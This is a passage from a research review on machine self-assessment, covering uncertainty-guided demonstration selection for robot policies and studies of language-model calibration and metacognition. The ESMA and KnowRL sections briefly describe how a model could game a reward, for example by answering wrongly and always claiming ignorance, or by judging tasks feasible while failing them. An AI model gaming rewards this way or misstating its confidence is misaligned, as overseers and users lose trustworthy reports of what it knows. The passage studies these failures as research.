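| Training | Five tasks with new demonstrations | Other five tasks | All ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 32.0% | 87.6% | 59.8% |
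| Ordinary demonstrations, all old data | 33.2% | 87.2% | 60.2% |
| Uncertain moments, all old data | 49.2% | 95.6% | 72.4% |
| Uncertain moments, old data from all ten tasks | 47.2% | 90.0% | 68.6% |
| Uncertain moments, old data from the five weak tasks | 42.8% | 83.6% | 63.2% |
| Uncertain moments, no old data | 0.4% | 56.4% | 28.4% |
| Uncertain moments, no old data, much smaller updates | 34.4% | 91.2% | 62.8% |

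Without old data, the model forgot the other tasks and also succeeded only once in 250 attempts at the tasks it had just practised. Karli and Fitzgerald attribute this to the new data being narrow, since it covered only difficult situations. All the new demonstrations also began partway through a task, so the model may have lost the ability to get that far. This run kept the old range, so its 28.4% is best compared with the 61.6% from replay under the same setting, and the loss is still very large.

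The theory of active learning assumes that learners never forget, so it does not cover a risk that neural networks face. Selecting new examples for how informative they are also makes them unrepresentative. A network that selects its examples well may therefore need more protection against forgetting than one that learns from a random sample.

Replaying old data repaired the damage, and data from the ten tasks alone worked about as well as all the old data. But the replayed data had to cover every ability the model should keep. When it covered only the five weak tasks, performance on the others fell below its starting point. Two alternatives that restrict changes to the weights prevented most of the forgetting but also most of the learning. One used much smaller updates. The other, elastic weight consolidation, penalizes changes to the weights that matter most for old tasks and reached 61.4%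 overall.

The method used the model's self-assessment to find new material to learn. To protect what the model had already learned, it chose and mixed in old data by a fixed rule, without estimating what the model was about to forget.

### Disagreement between two copies

The vision-language-action models (VLAs) that Römer and colleagues study generate each movement by starting with random numbers and repeatedly adjusting them in a direction that the network computes, until the numbers describe a movement. To measure uncertainty, Römer and colleagues take one pretrained model and fine-tune it twice on the same data in different random orders. The two copies should agree where the data determine what to do and differ where they don't.

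Comparing the finished movements would be misleading. A robot can often pick up a cup by the handle or by the rim, so even two identical copies could produce different movements if they began with different random numbers. Römer and colleagues therefore run one copy and check, at every step, which direction the other copy would have pushed from the same point. If $v^1$ and $v^2$ are the two directions at point $x_\ell$, and there are $N$ steps, the score is

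$$u = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{\ell=0}^{N-1} \frac{s_\ell}{1-s_\ell}\,\bigl\lVert v^1(x_\ell) - v^2(x_\ell)\bigr\rVert^2, \qquad s_\ell = \frac{\ell}{N}$$

averaged over several random starting points and over both choices of which copy to run. Two identical copies score zero, however many good ways there are to pick up the cup. The weight $s/(1-s)$ makes late disagreements count more. With ten steps, the last one carries nearly half of the total weight.

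Römer and colleagues justify the weight by proving that, under some regularity conditions, the corresponding integral equals the Kullback–Leibler divergence (a standard measure of how much two distributions differ) between the two models' distributions of movements. The average divergence between pairs of models is an approximate upper limit on the mutual-information score from the theory of active learning. The estimate comes from the learner and a second, very similar model, so it needs no separately trained detector.

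Their selection method, SAVE, scores the uncertainty of every candidate task's opening scenes before the robot moves. It averages the scores within each task to get $U_k$ and picks task $k$ with probability proportional to $U_k^{\tau}$. It then requests a demonstration from that task's most uncertain opening scene. The temperature $\tau$ sets how strongly SAVE favours uncertain tasks. If three tasks have average scores of 1, 2 and 4, the most uncertain one gets 57% of the requests at $\tau = 1$ and 76% at $\tau = 2$. Always choosing the highest score would use too many requests on a few odd scenes. After each batch of requests, both copies train on an equal mix of old and new data.

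### How many demonstrations does this save?

Technische Universität München's *“Self-reflective” robot recognizes its limitations* (2026), a press release about this work, says that the method cuts the amount of training by "up to 20%". The paper reports larger savings in simulation with SmolVLA, a small VLA with about 550 million parameters. SAVE needed 50% fewer demonstrations than random selection to match the success that random selection reached near the end of training. It needed 22% fewer than the best competing uncertainty score, which also compares the two copies but assumes their movements follow a bell curve.

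The saving depends on the target success rate, so a single percentage doesn't fully describe it. To reach 40% success, SmolVLA needed about 25 demonstrations with SAVE and 28 with random selection, a saving of 12%. To reach 50%, it needed about 30 and 43, a saving of 31%. With another VLA, the saving at 45% success was 13%. SmolVLA's larger saving at the higher target fits the simple calculation for a robot that lacks some of its skills, in which knowing which skills are missing helps most when few are left to learn.

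Römer and colleagues also tested SAVE on a real robot arm with three tasks, such as placing a Lego brick in a drawer and closing it. After 150 demonstrations, its average success rate was 47%, counting partly completed tasks as partial successes. Rival methods, including random selection, reached between 22% and 39% with the same number of demonstrations. Each evaluation had only 30 trials, so SAVE's 8-point lead over the best of them may partly be luck.

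The press release also says that the robot avoids forgetting by storing each new skill in an adapter, a small set of weights added without changing the existing ones. SAVE uses replay instead, and the adapters seem to come from a separate project by the same group. Adapters address forgetting, but the robot then has to recognize which one a task needs, which requires some self-knowledge.

Better uncertainty scores led to better learning in these experiments. Römer and colleagues measured how closely each score's ranking of tasks by uncertainty matched their ranking by failure. They call this calibration, but it is closer to discrimination. With SmolVLA, their own score had a rank correlation of 0.71, and SAVE ended at 66% success. The best rival score had a correlation of 0.62 and ended at 61%. A score based on comparing finished movements had a correlation of 0.50 and ended at 56%, while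 random selection ended at 53%. In a simpler simulation, where a robot pushes a T-shaped block, selection by finished movements ended slightly below random selection.

One would expect this kind of pattern if efficiency depended on the quality of self-assessment. However, it rests on three scores, and another group did not fully reproduce it.

### A cheaper estimate and a plain count

Keeping a second copy of a model takes a lot of extra compute, because developers have to train it in every round. In *Post-hoc Epistemic Uncertainty for Vision–Language–Action Policies*, Keller, Bloße and colleagues (2026) asked whether one copy is enough. They replaced SAVE's uncertainty score and changed nothing else.

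Their score, the kernel variance, measures how far a new situation is from the situations in the training data. The distance is between embeddings, the lists of numbers by which the network represents what it sees and the instruction it has received. If the training data contained a single situation at distance $d$ from the new one, the score would be approximately

$$u = 1 - e^{-d^2/\ell^2}$$

where $\ell$ sets how quickly familiarity fades. At zero distance the score is 0, at distance $\ell$ it is 0.63, and at twice that distance it is 0.98. With many training situations, the calculation also takes into account how much they overlap, so ten near-identical demonstrations count for little more than one. The calculation is an addition to the model, but it needs no labels and no training, and it reads the learner's own representation of the situation. It never uses the outcome of an attempt,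 so strictly speaking it measures what the robot has seen, not what it can do.

The table gives the results after 75 requests on the same simulated tasks, next to the original results for SAVE. Keller and colleagues tried two versions of their score, one based on the part of the network that processes images and language, and the other on the part that generates movements.

| How SAVE chooses demonstrations | Final success, Römer and colleagues | Final success, Keller and colleagues | Demonstrations that were new | Extra computing per round |
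|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disagreement between two copies | 67.1% | 61.9% | 69 | 44 minutes |
| Best rival score from two copies | 64.0% | 64.4% | 63 | 45 minutes |
| Kernel variance, image and language part | – | 65.7% | 75 | 1 minute |
| Kernel variance, movement part | – | 61.8% | 75 | 12 minutes |
| Random selection | 54.6% | 54.7% | 46 | none |

Every uncertainty score again beat random selection, which is good evidence that the advantage is real. But two-copy disagreement's lead over random selection shrank from 12.5 points to about 7. The order of the scores also changed, and the rival two-copy score led to higher final success than disagreement did, even though it predicted failures less well. With three training runs per method, Keller and colleagues don't claim that any uncertainty score is better than another, or that they are equivalent.

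Part of the advantage may come simply from avoiding duplicates, as the column of new demonstrations suggests. The experiment allowed methods to request demonstrations that the model already had. Three of the ten tasks were in the training data from the start, and random selection chose among all ten equally, so it wasted 29 of its 75 requests on average. The two-copy disagreement wasted about six, and the kernel variance wasted none. A list of the demonstrations already collected would have prevented the same waste. Comparing the methods with random selection among only new demonstrations would be a better test, and would probably show a smaller lead.

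Keller and colleagues found that the number of demonstrations the model had trained on for each task predicted the robot's success rate at least as well as any uncertainty score. The count had a rank correlation of 0.82 with success, compared with 0.75 for the two-copy disagreement and 0.77 for the better kernel score. At the start of training, when the model had no demonstrations for seven of the ten tasks, the count predicted success almost perfectly. The benchmark therefore mostly measures how well a score identifies tasks that lack data.

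Römer and colleagues found similar results. Choosing tasks by uncertainty instead of evenly added 11 points to SAVE's success rate, and choosing the opening scene within a task by uncertainty instead of at random added about 3.

Noticing which tasks lack data is still useful, because a robot in someone's home can't look up how many demonstrations it has had of a task that nobody named in advance. But the benchmark gives little evidence about the harder ability to recognize difficult cases *within* a familiar task.

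### Difficult cases within a task

Keller and colleagues tested that ability by using the uncertainty scores to choose which situations to hand over to a stronger model. On a scale where 0 is no better than handing over at random and 1 is choosing with perfect hindsight, the best uncertainty score reached 0.11 within a task, and the two-copy disagreement reached 0.07.

Part of the reason is that the outcomes depended largely on luck. After ten rounds of training, 44% of the variation in success was between repeated attempts from the same starting position. Even a record of what happened in one earlier attempt reached only 0.27 on the scale, so the difficult cases were hard to identify even afterwards, and no score could have done very well.

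Keller and colleagues then made some cases reliably difficult, for example by rewording the instruction or blacking out the camera on the robot's wrist. In these tests, the disagreement between the two copies reached 0.40 and the better kernel score reached 0.46. The stronger model had trained on the same kinds of changes, so it could usually help. With the wrist camera blacked out, it succeeded in half its attempts, while the original model always failed.

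These tests also showed two reasons why unfamiliarity can be a poor basis for asking for help. Some unfamiliar-looking changes, such as slight noise in the images, did no harm. And when something partly hid the target object, handing over to the stronger model lowered performance by 9 points, because that model handled the obstruction worse than the original did. The value of asking depends on the helper's ability as well as the learner's ignorance, and none of these scores reflects the helper's ability.

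Some uncertainty can be detected only by considering a model's inputs together. For example, an instruction may name an object that isn't in the room. Both the instruction and the room may be familiar, so scoring each separately reveals nothing unusual. Scores computed from the network's combined representation detected such mismatches almost perfectly. That representation contains information about the model's own uncertainty that is hard to get from a list of past demonstrations.

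### Acting, asking or learning

So far, the robot's only response to uncertainty has been to request a demonstration, but it may be unsure for different reasons that need different responses. If someone tells a robot to "move the cup to a bin" and there are two bins, asking which one she means takes less effort than a demonstration.

*When to Act, Ask, or Learn* (Yuan, Wu and Bajcsy, 2026) presents a system that lets a robot choose between acting, asking a question and asking a person to take over. The robot generates ten possible movements. A separate model predicts what each would lead to, and a vision-language model (Google's Gemini) describes the predicted outcomes in words. Gemini then estimates how likely each outcome is to be what the user wants, with "none of the above" as an extra option.

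Because Gemini is often overconfident, Yuan and colleagues correct its estimates with a statistical method called conformal prediction. They collect 80 example tasks with known right answers. For each task, they record one minus the lowest probability that Gemini gave to any right answer. They want the robot's options to include all the right answers in at least 85% of cases, so they take the 69th smallest of these 80 numbers. If that number is 0.8, the robot will from then on consider every option to which Gemini gives a probability of at least 0.2.

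If only one movement remains, the robot carries it out. If Gemini assigns a probability of 55% to the left bin and 40% to the right one, both remain and the robot asks which one the user meant. If only "none of the above" remains, the robot can't do the task, so a person takes control and the robot learns from the correction. It stores what it learns in a small additional network that adjusts the original movements. The next time it generates movements, it applies this network to no more than half of them, which protects its old abilities.

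In two tasks on a real robot, Yuan and colleagues' method required people to intervene in about 5% to 6% of the time steps. An existing method, in which a person watches the robot and steps in when necessary, required intervention in 6% to 10%. A method that asks for help whenever several copies of the robot's model disagree required it in 16% to 26%. Yuan and colleagues explain that very different movements can all succeed, so disagreement about movements often triggers unnecessary requests.

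These figures count a clarifying question as a single time step and leave out the work of labelling the 80 examples. Yuan and colleagues repeat that work to recalibrate the system each time the robot learns something, because learning changes how it behaves. A system that learns every day would need new labelled examples every day, or some way to tell when its old calibration no longer holds.

In another comparison, each method received the same number of human corrections. The robot that had used the paper's own system ended with the highest success rate. But it could still ask clarifying questions in the final test, so its success rate doesn't measure only how much it learned from the corrections.

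All the self-assessment in this system comes from added components, while the original model contributes only its range of possible movements. The results show that good decisions about when to ask can make better use of a person's time, but they provide little evidence about whether the learner itself has to make those decisions.

### Language models that choose their own practice

Language-model agents are often limited by practice time, since a program can check many of their attempts without human help. Learning progress is a natural way to choose which goals to practice, but measuring it requires a record of past performance on each goal, and an agent with tens of thousands of possible goals will never have tried most of them.

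Loris Gaven and colleagues (2025) address this in *MAGELLAN*. Their agent, a small language model in a simulated text world, learns to predict from the wording of a goal how likely it is to succeed. It also keeps an older version of the predictor. The estimated learning progress on goal $g$ is then

$$\lvert p_{\text{now}}(g) - p_{\text{earlier}}(g) \rvert$$

MAGELLAN makes similar predictions for similar goals, so when an agent learns to grow one plant, its predicted success with other plants it has never tried also rises. Gaven and colleagues compared MAGELLAN with choosing goals at random, tracking each goal separately, and tracking expert-defined groups of goals. When the set of goals changed during training, only the agent with MAGELLAN mastered all the goals.

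This is one of the few cases in which the estimate comes from the learner in a strong sense, because the agent's own language model makes it and stays current by training on the agent's successes and failures. This can be an advantage because experts would have had to redraw their groups whenever the goals changed. It is uncertain whether the method works outside a small text world.

Developers of large models commonly use a simpler rule when they train models on mathematics and programming problems. The model attempts each problem several times, and training strengthens the attempts that did better than the group's average. If all the attempts succeed or all fail, there is no difference to learn from. For a problem that the model solves with probability $p$, the chance that $n$ attempts all have the same result is

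$$p^n + (1-p)^n$$

If a model solves a problem with probability $p$, the chance that eight attempts all succeed or all fail is under 1% when $p$ is 0.5 but about 66% when $p$ is 0.95 or 0.05. The model therefore wastes the fewest attempts on problems it solves about half the time.

*DAPO* (Qiying Yu and colleagues, 2025) discards problems on which the model's attempts all succeed or all fail, and replaces them with new ones. With this step added, the model's score on a mathematics competition rose from 42% to 50%. This compares versions of one training recipe, and the discarded attempts still use computing power.

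The estimate in this case is a success rate measured by a program outside the model, and the model never states its confidence. The rule can also fail when outcomes depend on chance. For example, it would keep selecting a problem that asked the model to guess coin flips.

*Efficiently Learning at Test-Time* (Jonas Hübotter and colleagues, 2025) introduces SIFT, a method for choosing texts to briefly fine-tune a language model on before it responds to each prompt. SIFT chooses stored texts that together most reduce an estimate of the model's uncertainty about its response, so a second copy of the same text adds little. It consistently beat choosing the texts most similar to the prompt, which are often near-copies of each other. This supports choosing by uncertainty over choosing by relevance alone, although the estimate comes from an added calculation, much like the kernel variance for robots.

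Self-assessment can also help an agent adapt even when it doesn't choose its training material. In MUSE, by Rodolfo Valiente and Praveen Pilly (2024), an agent learns to estimate whether it can succeed at a task and uses the estimate to choose between strategies. It solved more unfamiliar tasks than either a standard reinforcement-learning agent or an agent that relied on prompts alone. The benefit came largely from better decisions during a task, so MUSE is weaker evidence that self-assessment makes learning more efficient.

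### When choosing does no better than chance

Active learning has been studied for longer on text and images, where many of the results are disappointing. David Lowell, Zachary Lipton and Byron Wallace (2019), in *Practical Obstacles to Deploying Active Learning*, tested common methods on tasks such as classifying texts and finding names in them. Some methods beat random selection with some models and datasets, but the gains didn't carry over reliably to others. This is a serious problem for developers, who have to choose a method before they have the labels that would show whether it works.

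Lowell and colleagues also found that data can be too closely tied to the model that selected them. When they trained a different model on the selected examples, it didn't consistently do better than one trained on a random sample. Developers often replace their models, so examples that suited last year's model may not have been worth selecting over a random sample, which isn't biased toward any model.

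*Mind Your Outliers!* (Karamcheti et al., 2021) studied models that answer questions about images. Across five models and four datasets, a wide range of active-learning methods failed to beat random selection. The researchers traced the failure to groups of examples that the methods tended to choose but the models couldn't learn from. Some questions were about writing in an image that the model couldn't read, and others required outside knowledge. The models remained uncertain about these questions however many they saw, so the methods kept choosing more of them. When the researchers removed such examples from the pool, active learning became more efficient.

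Each of these questions has a right answer, but for the models they were like the static on the robot's television.

The robot experiments don't overturn these findings, because they mostly avoid the conditions that caused the failures. An expert had demonstrated every task, and the VLAs could learn at least something from the demonstrations. Random selection was also easy to improve on because the data were very uneven, with none for seven of the ten target tasks in SAVE's main benchmark. Each model generally trained on demonstrations selected using its own uncertainty, so the experiments don't test whether the data would suit a successor.

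A robot in a home would encounter tasks that it can't learn, perhaps because its gripper is too weak or its cameras can't see inside a pot. Its response would probably depend on how it measures uncertainty. If it compares the predictions of two copies of a model, these might still differ after many demonstrations, and the robot would keep requesting more. If it uses kernel variance, which falls after each demonstration whether or not the robot has learned anything, it would stop requesting demonstrations but treat the task as familiar while still failing at it.

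## Do language models know what they know?

To find out when a robot was unsure, researchers had to train a second copy of its model or add a calculation. They can also ask a language model how confident it is. The model can give a percentage, bet on its answer, or reply "yes" or "no" when asked whether it knows something, and researchers can check these replies against its answers. They can also estimate its confidence from the probabilities it assigns to possible answers or from the activity inside its network. The results depend a good deal on which signals a study uses and how it scores them.

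### Measuring confidence

The most common measure of calibration is the expected calibration error, or ECE. Researchers sort a model's answers into bins by confidence and compare the average confidence in each bin with the share of right answers. If bin $b$ holds $n_b$ of the $N$ answers, then

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_b \frac{n_b}{N}\,\bigl|\text{accuracy}_b - \text{confidence}_b\bigr|$$

Here is an example with invented numbers for 100 answers, 70 of them right.

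| Stated confidence | Answers | Right | Accuracy | Gap | Contribution to ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 50 | 40 | 80% | 15 points | 7.5 points |
| 75% | 30 | 18 | 60% | 15 points | 4.5 points |
| 55% | 20 | 12 | 60% | 5 points | 1.0 points |

The ECE is 13 points, or 0.13. Because it measures only calibration, it doesn't show whether confidence separates right answers from wrong ones.

Researchers often measure discrimination with the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). This is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. A value of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. The example has $70 \times 30 = 2{,}100$ pairs of a right and a wrong answer. The right answer has higher confidence in 944 of them and the same confidence in 712, so the AUROC is $(944 + 356)/2{,}100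 \approx 0.62$.

Suppose a developer subtracts 13 points from every confidence score. The ECE falls to about 0.05, but the AUROC stays at 0.62 because the order of the scores hasn't changed. Anyone with enough marked answers can correct a model's general overconfidence this way, but this kind of adjustment can't improve the ranking, which depends on how much information the confidence signal contains.

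When a model only says whether it knows an answer, researchers can use a measure from psychology called type-2 d′. Park, Meyerson and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models to Know What They Know*, define it as

$$d'_{\text{type 2}} = \Phi^{-1}(\text{hit rate}) - \Phi^{-1}(\text{false alarm rate})$$

The hit rate is how often the model answers "yes, I know" about questions it gets right, and the false alarm rate is how often it does so about questions it gets wrong. The function $\Phi^{-1}$ converts each rate into a position on a bell curve. If a model answers "yes" about 69% of the questions it gets right and 31% of those it gets wrong, its d′ is $0.5 - (-0.5) = 1$. If it then answers "yes" more readily about all questions, and the rates rise to 93% and 69%, its d′ is $1.5 - 0.5$, which is still 1.

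A model can score well on simple agreement between its claims and its answers without being able to tell which answers are right. If it answers 90% of questions correctly, it can reach 90% agreement by always claiming to know. But a model that claims to know equally often whether it is right or wrong has a d′ of zero. Park and colleagues treat values around 0.5 as low, 1 as moderate and 2.5 as nearly perfect.

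Metacognitive sensitivity, or how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones, can also depend on how good someone is at the task. Liu and colleagues describe the M-ratio, which divides metacognitive sensitivity by task sensitivity. This makes it fairer to compare a strong model with a weak one, though most studies of language models report simpler measures.

### Why models are overconfident

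In 2022, Saurav Kadavath and colleagues at Anthropic showed that language models could predict better than chance whether their answers would be right. In its 2023 report on GPT-4, OpenAI wrote that the model was well calibrated after its initial training on text, but lost much of that calibration after training on human preferences. One plausible reason is that predicting text rewards accurate probabilities, whereas people may prefer answers that sound sure. *It's Time to Optimize LLMs for Self-Consistency* (2026) cites later work showing that models are often overconfident and that reinforcement learning makes their calibration worse.

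Scoring also encourages guessing. Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer (2026), in *LLMs learn different forms of metacognition*, cite Adam Kalai and colleagues (2025) for the argument that training and evaluation reward models for always producing an answer. Suppose a test gives one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A model with a 20% chance of being right gains 0.2 points on average by guessing and nothing by admitting ignorance. If a wrong answer costs $c$ points, guessing pays only when the chance of being right is above

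$$\frac{c}{1+c}$$

If a correct answer earns one point and abstaining earns zero, a model should answer only when its chance of being right is above 50% for a wrong-answer penalty of one point, or above 75% for a penalty of three. The penalty gives the model a reason to abstain, but the model still has to recognize when its chance of being right is low.

Rewarding honest confidence directly doesn't always work either. *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence* (2026) describes an attempt to train Qwen3-14B, an open model from Alibaba, with a reward for both right answers and calibration. Calibration was measured by the Brier score, the squared difference between stated confidence and the outcome, which is lowest on average when a model states its true chance of being right. Over 437 training steps, the model's average confidence stayed between 0.91 and 0.93 while its accuracy varied between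 0.69 and 0.81.

Part of the reason may be that the reward for accurate confidence is small. If a model has a 70% chance of being right but states 92%, its average Brier score is worse by $(0.92 - 0.70)^2 \approx 0.05$ than if it had stated 70%. If the two parts of the reward count equally, a right answer adds about 20 times as much reward as correcting that overconfidence. The researchers had also tuned these runs only lightly. When they instead trained the same model on examples of suitable confidence statements, its ECE on similar questions fell to 0.031.

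### How well do current models do?

Park and colleagues asked models trivia questions and, in separate sessions, whether they knew the answers, so that a model couldn't see its own answer and defend it. The table gives results for three commercial models and a small open one. The "yes" rates are calculated from other rates in the study.

| Model | Accuracy | Says "yes" when right | Says "yes" when wrong | Simple agreement | d′ |
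|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT 5.2 | 85% | 95% | 77% | 85% | 0.94 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 93% | 97% | 88% | 91% | 0.68 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 93% | 84% | 53% | 82% | 0.95 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 36% | 23% | 15% | 63% | 0.29 |

All three commercial models claimed to know most of the answers they got wrong. GPT 5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 distinguished their right answers from their wrong ones about equally well, even though GPT 5.2 said "yes" much more often. Gemini 3 Flash had the highest agreement and the lowest d′ of the three, because it was usually right and almost always said "yes".

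These models got few trivia questions wrong, so their scores depend on a small and perhaps unusual set of errors. Newer versions have since come out. In the Qwen2.5 family, d′ rose with size, from 0.20 at 1.5 billion parameters to 0.64 at 7 billion, so larger or newer models may do better.

### Knowing without acting

A learner also has to use what it knows about itself. In *MIRROR*, Wang (2026) tested whether 16 language models from eight developers do this. He first measured each model's accuracy in eight areas, such as arithmetic and spatial reasoning, and called an area weak if the model scored below its own median there. He then gave the models tasks with two parts that needed different skills. For each part, a model could answer alone, use a tool or pass the problem on.

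Wang compared four conditions, mainly by the share of weak-area parts that a model attempted alone and got wrong.

| Condition | Failures after going ahead alone |
|---|---|
| No information about its abilities | 60.0% |
| The model sees its own scores in each area | 60.5% |
| It also gets instructions on how to use the scores | 51.4% |
| An outside program uses the scores to restrict it | 14.3% |

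The second condition is the most informative. It gave each model a reliable account of its strengths and weaknesses, but the models' behaviour didn't change. Unlike the participants in Begg's memory experiment, the models were free to act on this information.

The low figure for the outside program is partly true by definition, because a model that is stopped from working alone in weak areas can't fail alone there. About 39% of the handovers were unnecessary, because the model would have succeeded alone. Overall success is a better test of the program, and it rose from 37.3% to 47.5% with a helper that was right only about half the time. The drop in failures ranges from 53% to 76% across Wang's analyses, but is large in all of them.

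Wang reports that models identify their relative strengths better than chance, but some of his evidence on confidence is hard to interpret. He asked models to bet between 1 and 10 points on an answer, which they would win if right and lose if wrong. A model should therefore bet all 10 points whether it is 60% or 99% sure. Wang then converts the bets into probabilities to calculate expected calibration error (ECE), which ranges from 0.083 to 0.526, so a model that bet sensibly could appear badly overconfident. He acknowledges that the rule doesn't strictly reward honest confidence, and he bases his main conclusions on the models' behavior.

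He also tested whether self-knowledge transfers from one task to another. If a model is poor at spatial reasoning, for example, it should be more cautious about a task that requires that skill but doesn't mention it. Across 11 models, the average rank correlation between accuracy in an area and caution or confidence on such tasks was only 0.02 to 0.18. This measure ignores the sign of each correlation, so even a model with no transfer would tend to score slightly above zero. Models also misjudged their abilities on tasks that combined two areas. In the larger of two tests, every model's average confidence was above 73%, while its accuracy was below 54%.

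In an experiment more directly relevant to learning, Wang gave models feedback on their performance in one area and then compared their bets there with their bets in an unrelated area. For most models, the difference was close to zero. An estimate that doesn't respond to feedback will become outdated as the learner changes, which is the problem that intrinsic metacognition was supposed to solve. But this feedback came within a session and didn't change the models' weights. MAGELLAN, which trains its predictor on the agent's successes and failures, shows that a language model's estimates can stay up to date with the right training.

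### Using a feeling of knowing

Cao, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Know When They Know, but Do Not Act on It*, found a similar gap in how models solve problems. Before attempting each problem, nine models rated how likely they were to solve it, a judgement psychologists call a feeling of knowing. Afterwards, they rated their confidence in their answer. Both ratings predicted success, but the models didn't consistently reason for longer when their confidence was low.

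Cao and colleagues then built a program that uses the ratings. They gave each model 100 practice problems with known answers and trained a small classifier to decide, from the two ratings, whether to trust an attempt. If the classifier rejects an attempt, the model tries again. The program provides the model's earlier answers and reasons for doubt, but not its earlier reasoning, which might lead it to repeat a mistake. After several attempts, a separate step chooses among the answers.

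With Claude Sonnet 4.6, this raised accuracy on 1,859 problems in science, programming and visual reasoning from 48.3% to 56.9%. Part of the gain comes from extra computing, since the model made 2.4 attempts per problem on average and the cost rose from $0.29 to $0.78. But making four attempts at every problem and combining them reached only 53.7%, at a cost of $1.42. Choosing which problems got extra attempts therefore seems to have helped, along with the way the program handled retries.

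The ratings were useful for comparing different problems, but they didn't reliably identify the best of several attempts at the same problem, so Cao and colleagues hid them from the step that chose the final answer. A model with this kind of confidence could be better at choosing which problems to practise than at choosing which of its own solutions to learn from.

In both studies, people or a program supplied the rule for acting on the model's self-knowledge. This supports the view that control is extrinsic, at least for models that developers haven't trained to act on their confidence. Wang notes that reinforcement learning has partly closed the gap between knowing and acting in some settings, so the gap may reflect current training more than a permanent limit.

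### Can training improve self-knowledge?

*KnowRL* (Kale and Dhami, 2025) trains a model to judge consistently whether it can do a task, without human labelling. The model invents tasks that it considers feasible or infeasible for itself, then judges each one eight times. Its reward is the share of judgements that agree with the majority. If it calls a task feasible in six of eight judgements, for example, the reward is 0.75.

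After 30 rounds, Llama 3.1 8B improved from 33.6% to 43.0% on a test of whether it gives consistent judgements about tasks it has invented. Kale and Dhami describe this as a 28% gain, which is relative to the starting score. That test is close to what the training rewarded. On an outside test of recognizing unanswerable questions, the model's F1 score, which penalizes both missed cases and false alarms, rose from 56.1 to 63.1.

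A model that judges a task feasible eight times out of eight gets the full reward, even if it fails every time it tries the task. The models also tended to invent tasks that were too easy or too complicated, because these made agreement easier, so Kale and Dhami had to filter them out. The outside test provides some reassurance, but it mostly measures whether a model can tell if a question has an answer, not whether it can tell if it knows that answer.

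Park and colleagues instead compare what a model claims to know with what it gets right. Their method, ESMA, makes many copies of a model, each with small random changes to its weights. Each copy answers factual questions and, separately, says whether it knows the answers. ESMA then moves the original weights towards the changes that earned the highest rewards, and repeats.

| | Says "yes, I know" | Says "no" |
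|---|---|---|
| Answers correctly | 2 points | 1 point |
| Answers wrongly | 0 points | 1 point |

A model rewarded only for agreement could cheat by answering every question wrongly and always claiming ignorance. With the points in the table, a model does best by answering correctly and saying that it knows the answer. The training raised the d′ of Qwen2.5 3B from 0.29 to 1.02, slightly above the three commercial models. The trained model said "yes" for about 71% of the questions it got right and 31% of those it got wrong. Its accuracy also rose from 36% to 51%, so the training changed more than its self-knowledge.

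The most relevant test for a continual learner uses new facts. Park and colleagues taught a model invented facts, which it couldn't have seen before, and then used ordinary trivia to train it to recognize what it knew. The model also became better at recognizing which of the invented facts it knew, although that training hadn't included them. This makes it less likely that the model was only judging how familiar a subject sounded.

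But the model learned the facts *before* the self-knowledge training. A deployed learner would need an ability that keeps working as it learns new facts after that training. *Evaluating Persistent Calibration under Evolving Model Knowledge* (2026) studies this problem.

Training can also improve one kind of self-knowledge at the expense of another. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) reports that training on examples of calibrated confidence made models less overconfident on unfamiliar kinds of problems, reducing ECE from 0.47 to 0.25. But it also made them slightly worse at distinguishing their right answers from their wrong ones, and AUROC fell from 0.66 to 0.61. Adding reinforcement learning that rewarded making this distinction gave the best results overall.

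*Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026) trained a language-model agent to estimate its chance of success while it worked through household tasks in a text world. Rewarding the agent for calibration improved its estimates, but rewarding it only for correct formatting did not. In one test, however, the training did little to improve the agent's ability to rank whole tasks by how likely it was to succeed. A learner choosing what to practise needs that ability more than it needs to know how a particular attempt is going.

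### What the training teaches

Yax and colleagues trained ten fairly small open models to predict their own accuracy on multiple-choice questions about science, medicine and arithmetic. Each model made its prediction before answering, and the researchers tested it on topics they had left out of the training. The correlation between confidence and accuracy was 0.04 before training and 0.73 afterwards. Some of that increase may come from the way the researchers measured confidence, because they asked the models to state it in words before training and read it from the network's internal activity afterwards.

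They then compared the trained confidence with two things. One was accuracy, the probability that the model assigned to the right option. The other was output consistency, which measures how concentrated its answers are on one option, right or wrong. For a question with $M$ options,

$$\text{consistency} = 1 - \frac{H(p)}{\log M}$$

where $H(p)$ is the entropy of the model's probabilities. Suppose a model assigns 97% to one of four options and 1% to each of the others. Its consistency is about 0.88. If the favoured option is right, its accuracy is 0.97, and if it is wrong, its accuracy is 0.01. Consistency is the same in both cases.

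On arithmetic, where the test questions closely resembled the training questions, one model's confidence had a correlation of 0.99 with accuracy and 0.84 with consistency. On medicine, where the test covered separate specialties such as ophthalmology, the correlations were 0.81 with accuracy and 0.94 with consistency. The confidence of models trained on arithmetic also followed accuracy on new arithmetic questions, but it followed consistency on science and medicine questions. In general, the further a question was from the training data, the more closely confidence followed consistency.

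Yax and colleagues suggest that the models learn two skills. On questions close to the training data, a model learns its track record, as an outside observer could by watching it answer. On other questions, it relies on how settled its answer is. The first skill is consistent with the robot experiments, in which a plain count of past demonstrations predicted success as well as any uncertainty score. The second is self-assessment in a stronger sense, but it can't distinguish a well-founded belief from a false one that the model holds just as firmly.

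Human confidence seems to work in a similar way, as Proust's account of self-consistency suggested. Consistency can still be useful, and a correlation of 0.81 with accuracy is high. It works well when most of a model's firm beliefs are true, and it can reveal gaps where the model has no settled answer. But a continual learner most needs to assess itself on new material, where it has no track record. There, confidence may show what the learner hasn't learned but not what it has learned wrongly.

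These results come from small models that answered without reasoning first. A larger model that reasons at length might detect a contradiction between two of its beliefs and correct a confident error. Yax and colleagues didn't test this and leave open how much self-knowledge such a system could reach.

### Can a model observe its own states?

A model can describe itself accurately without observing its own internal state. It might say that it is bad at long multiplication because it was trained on many statements that language models are bad at it. To rule this out, researchers can change a model's internal state and check whether its description changes too.

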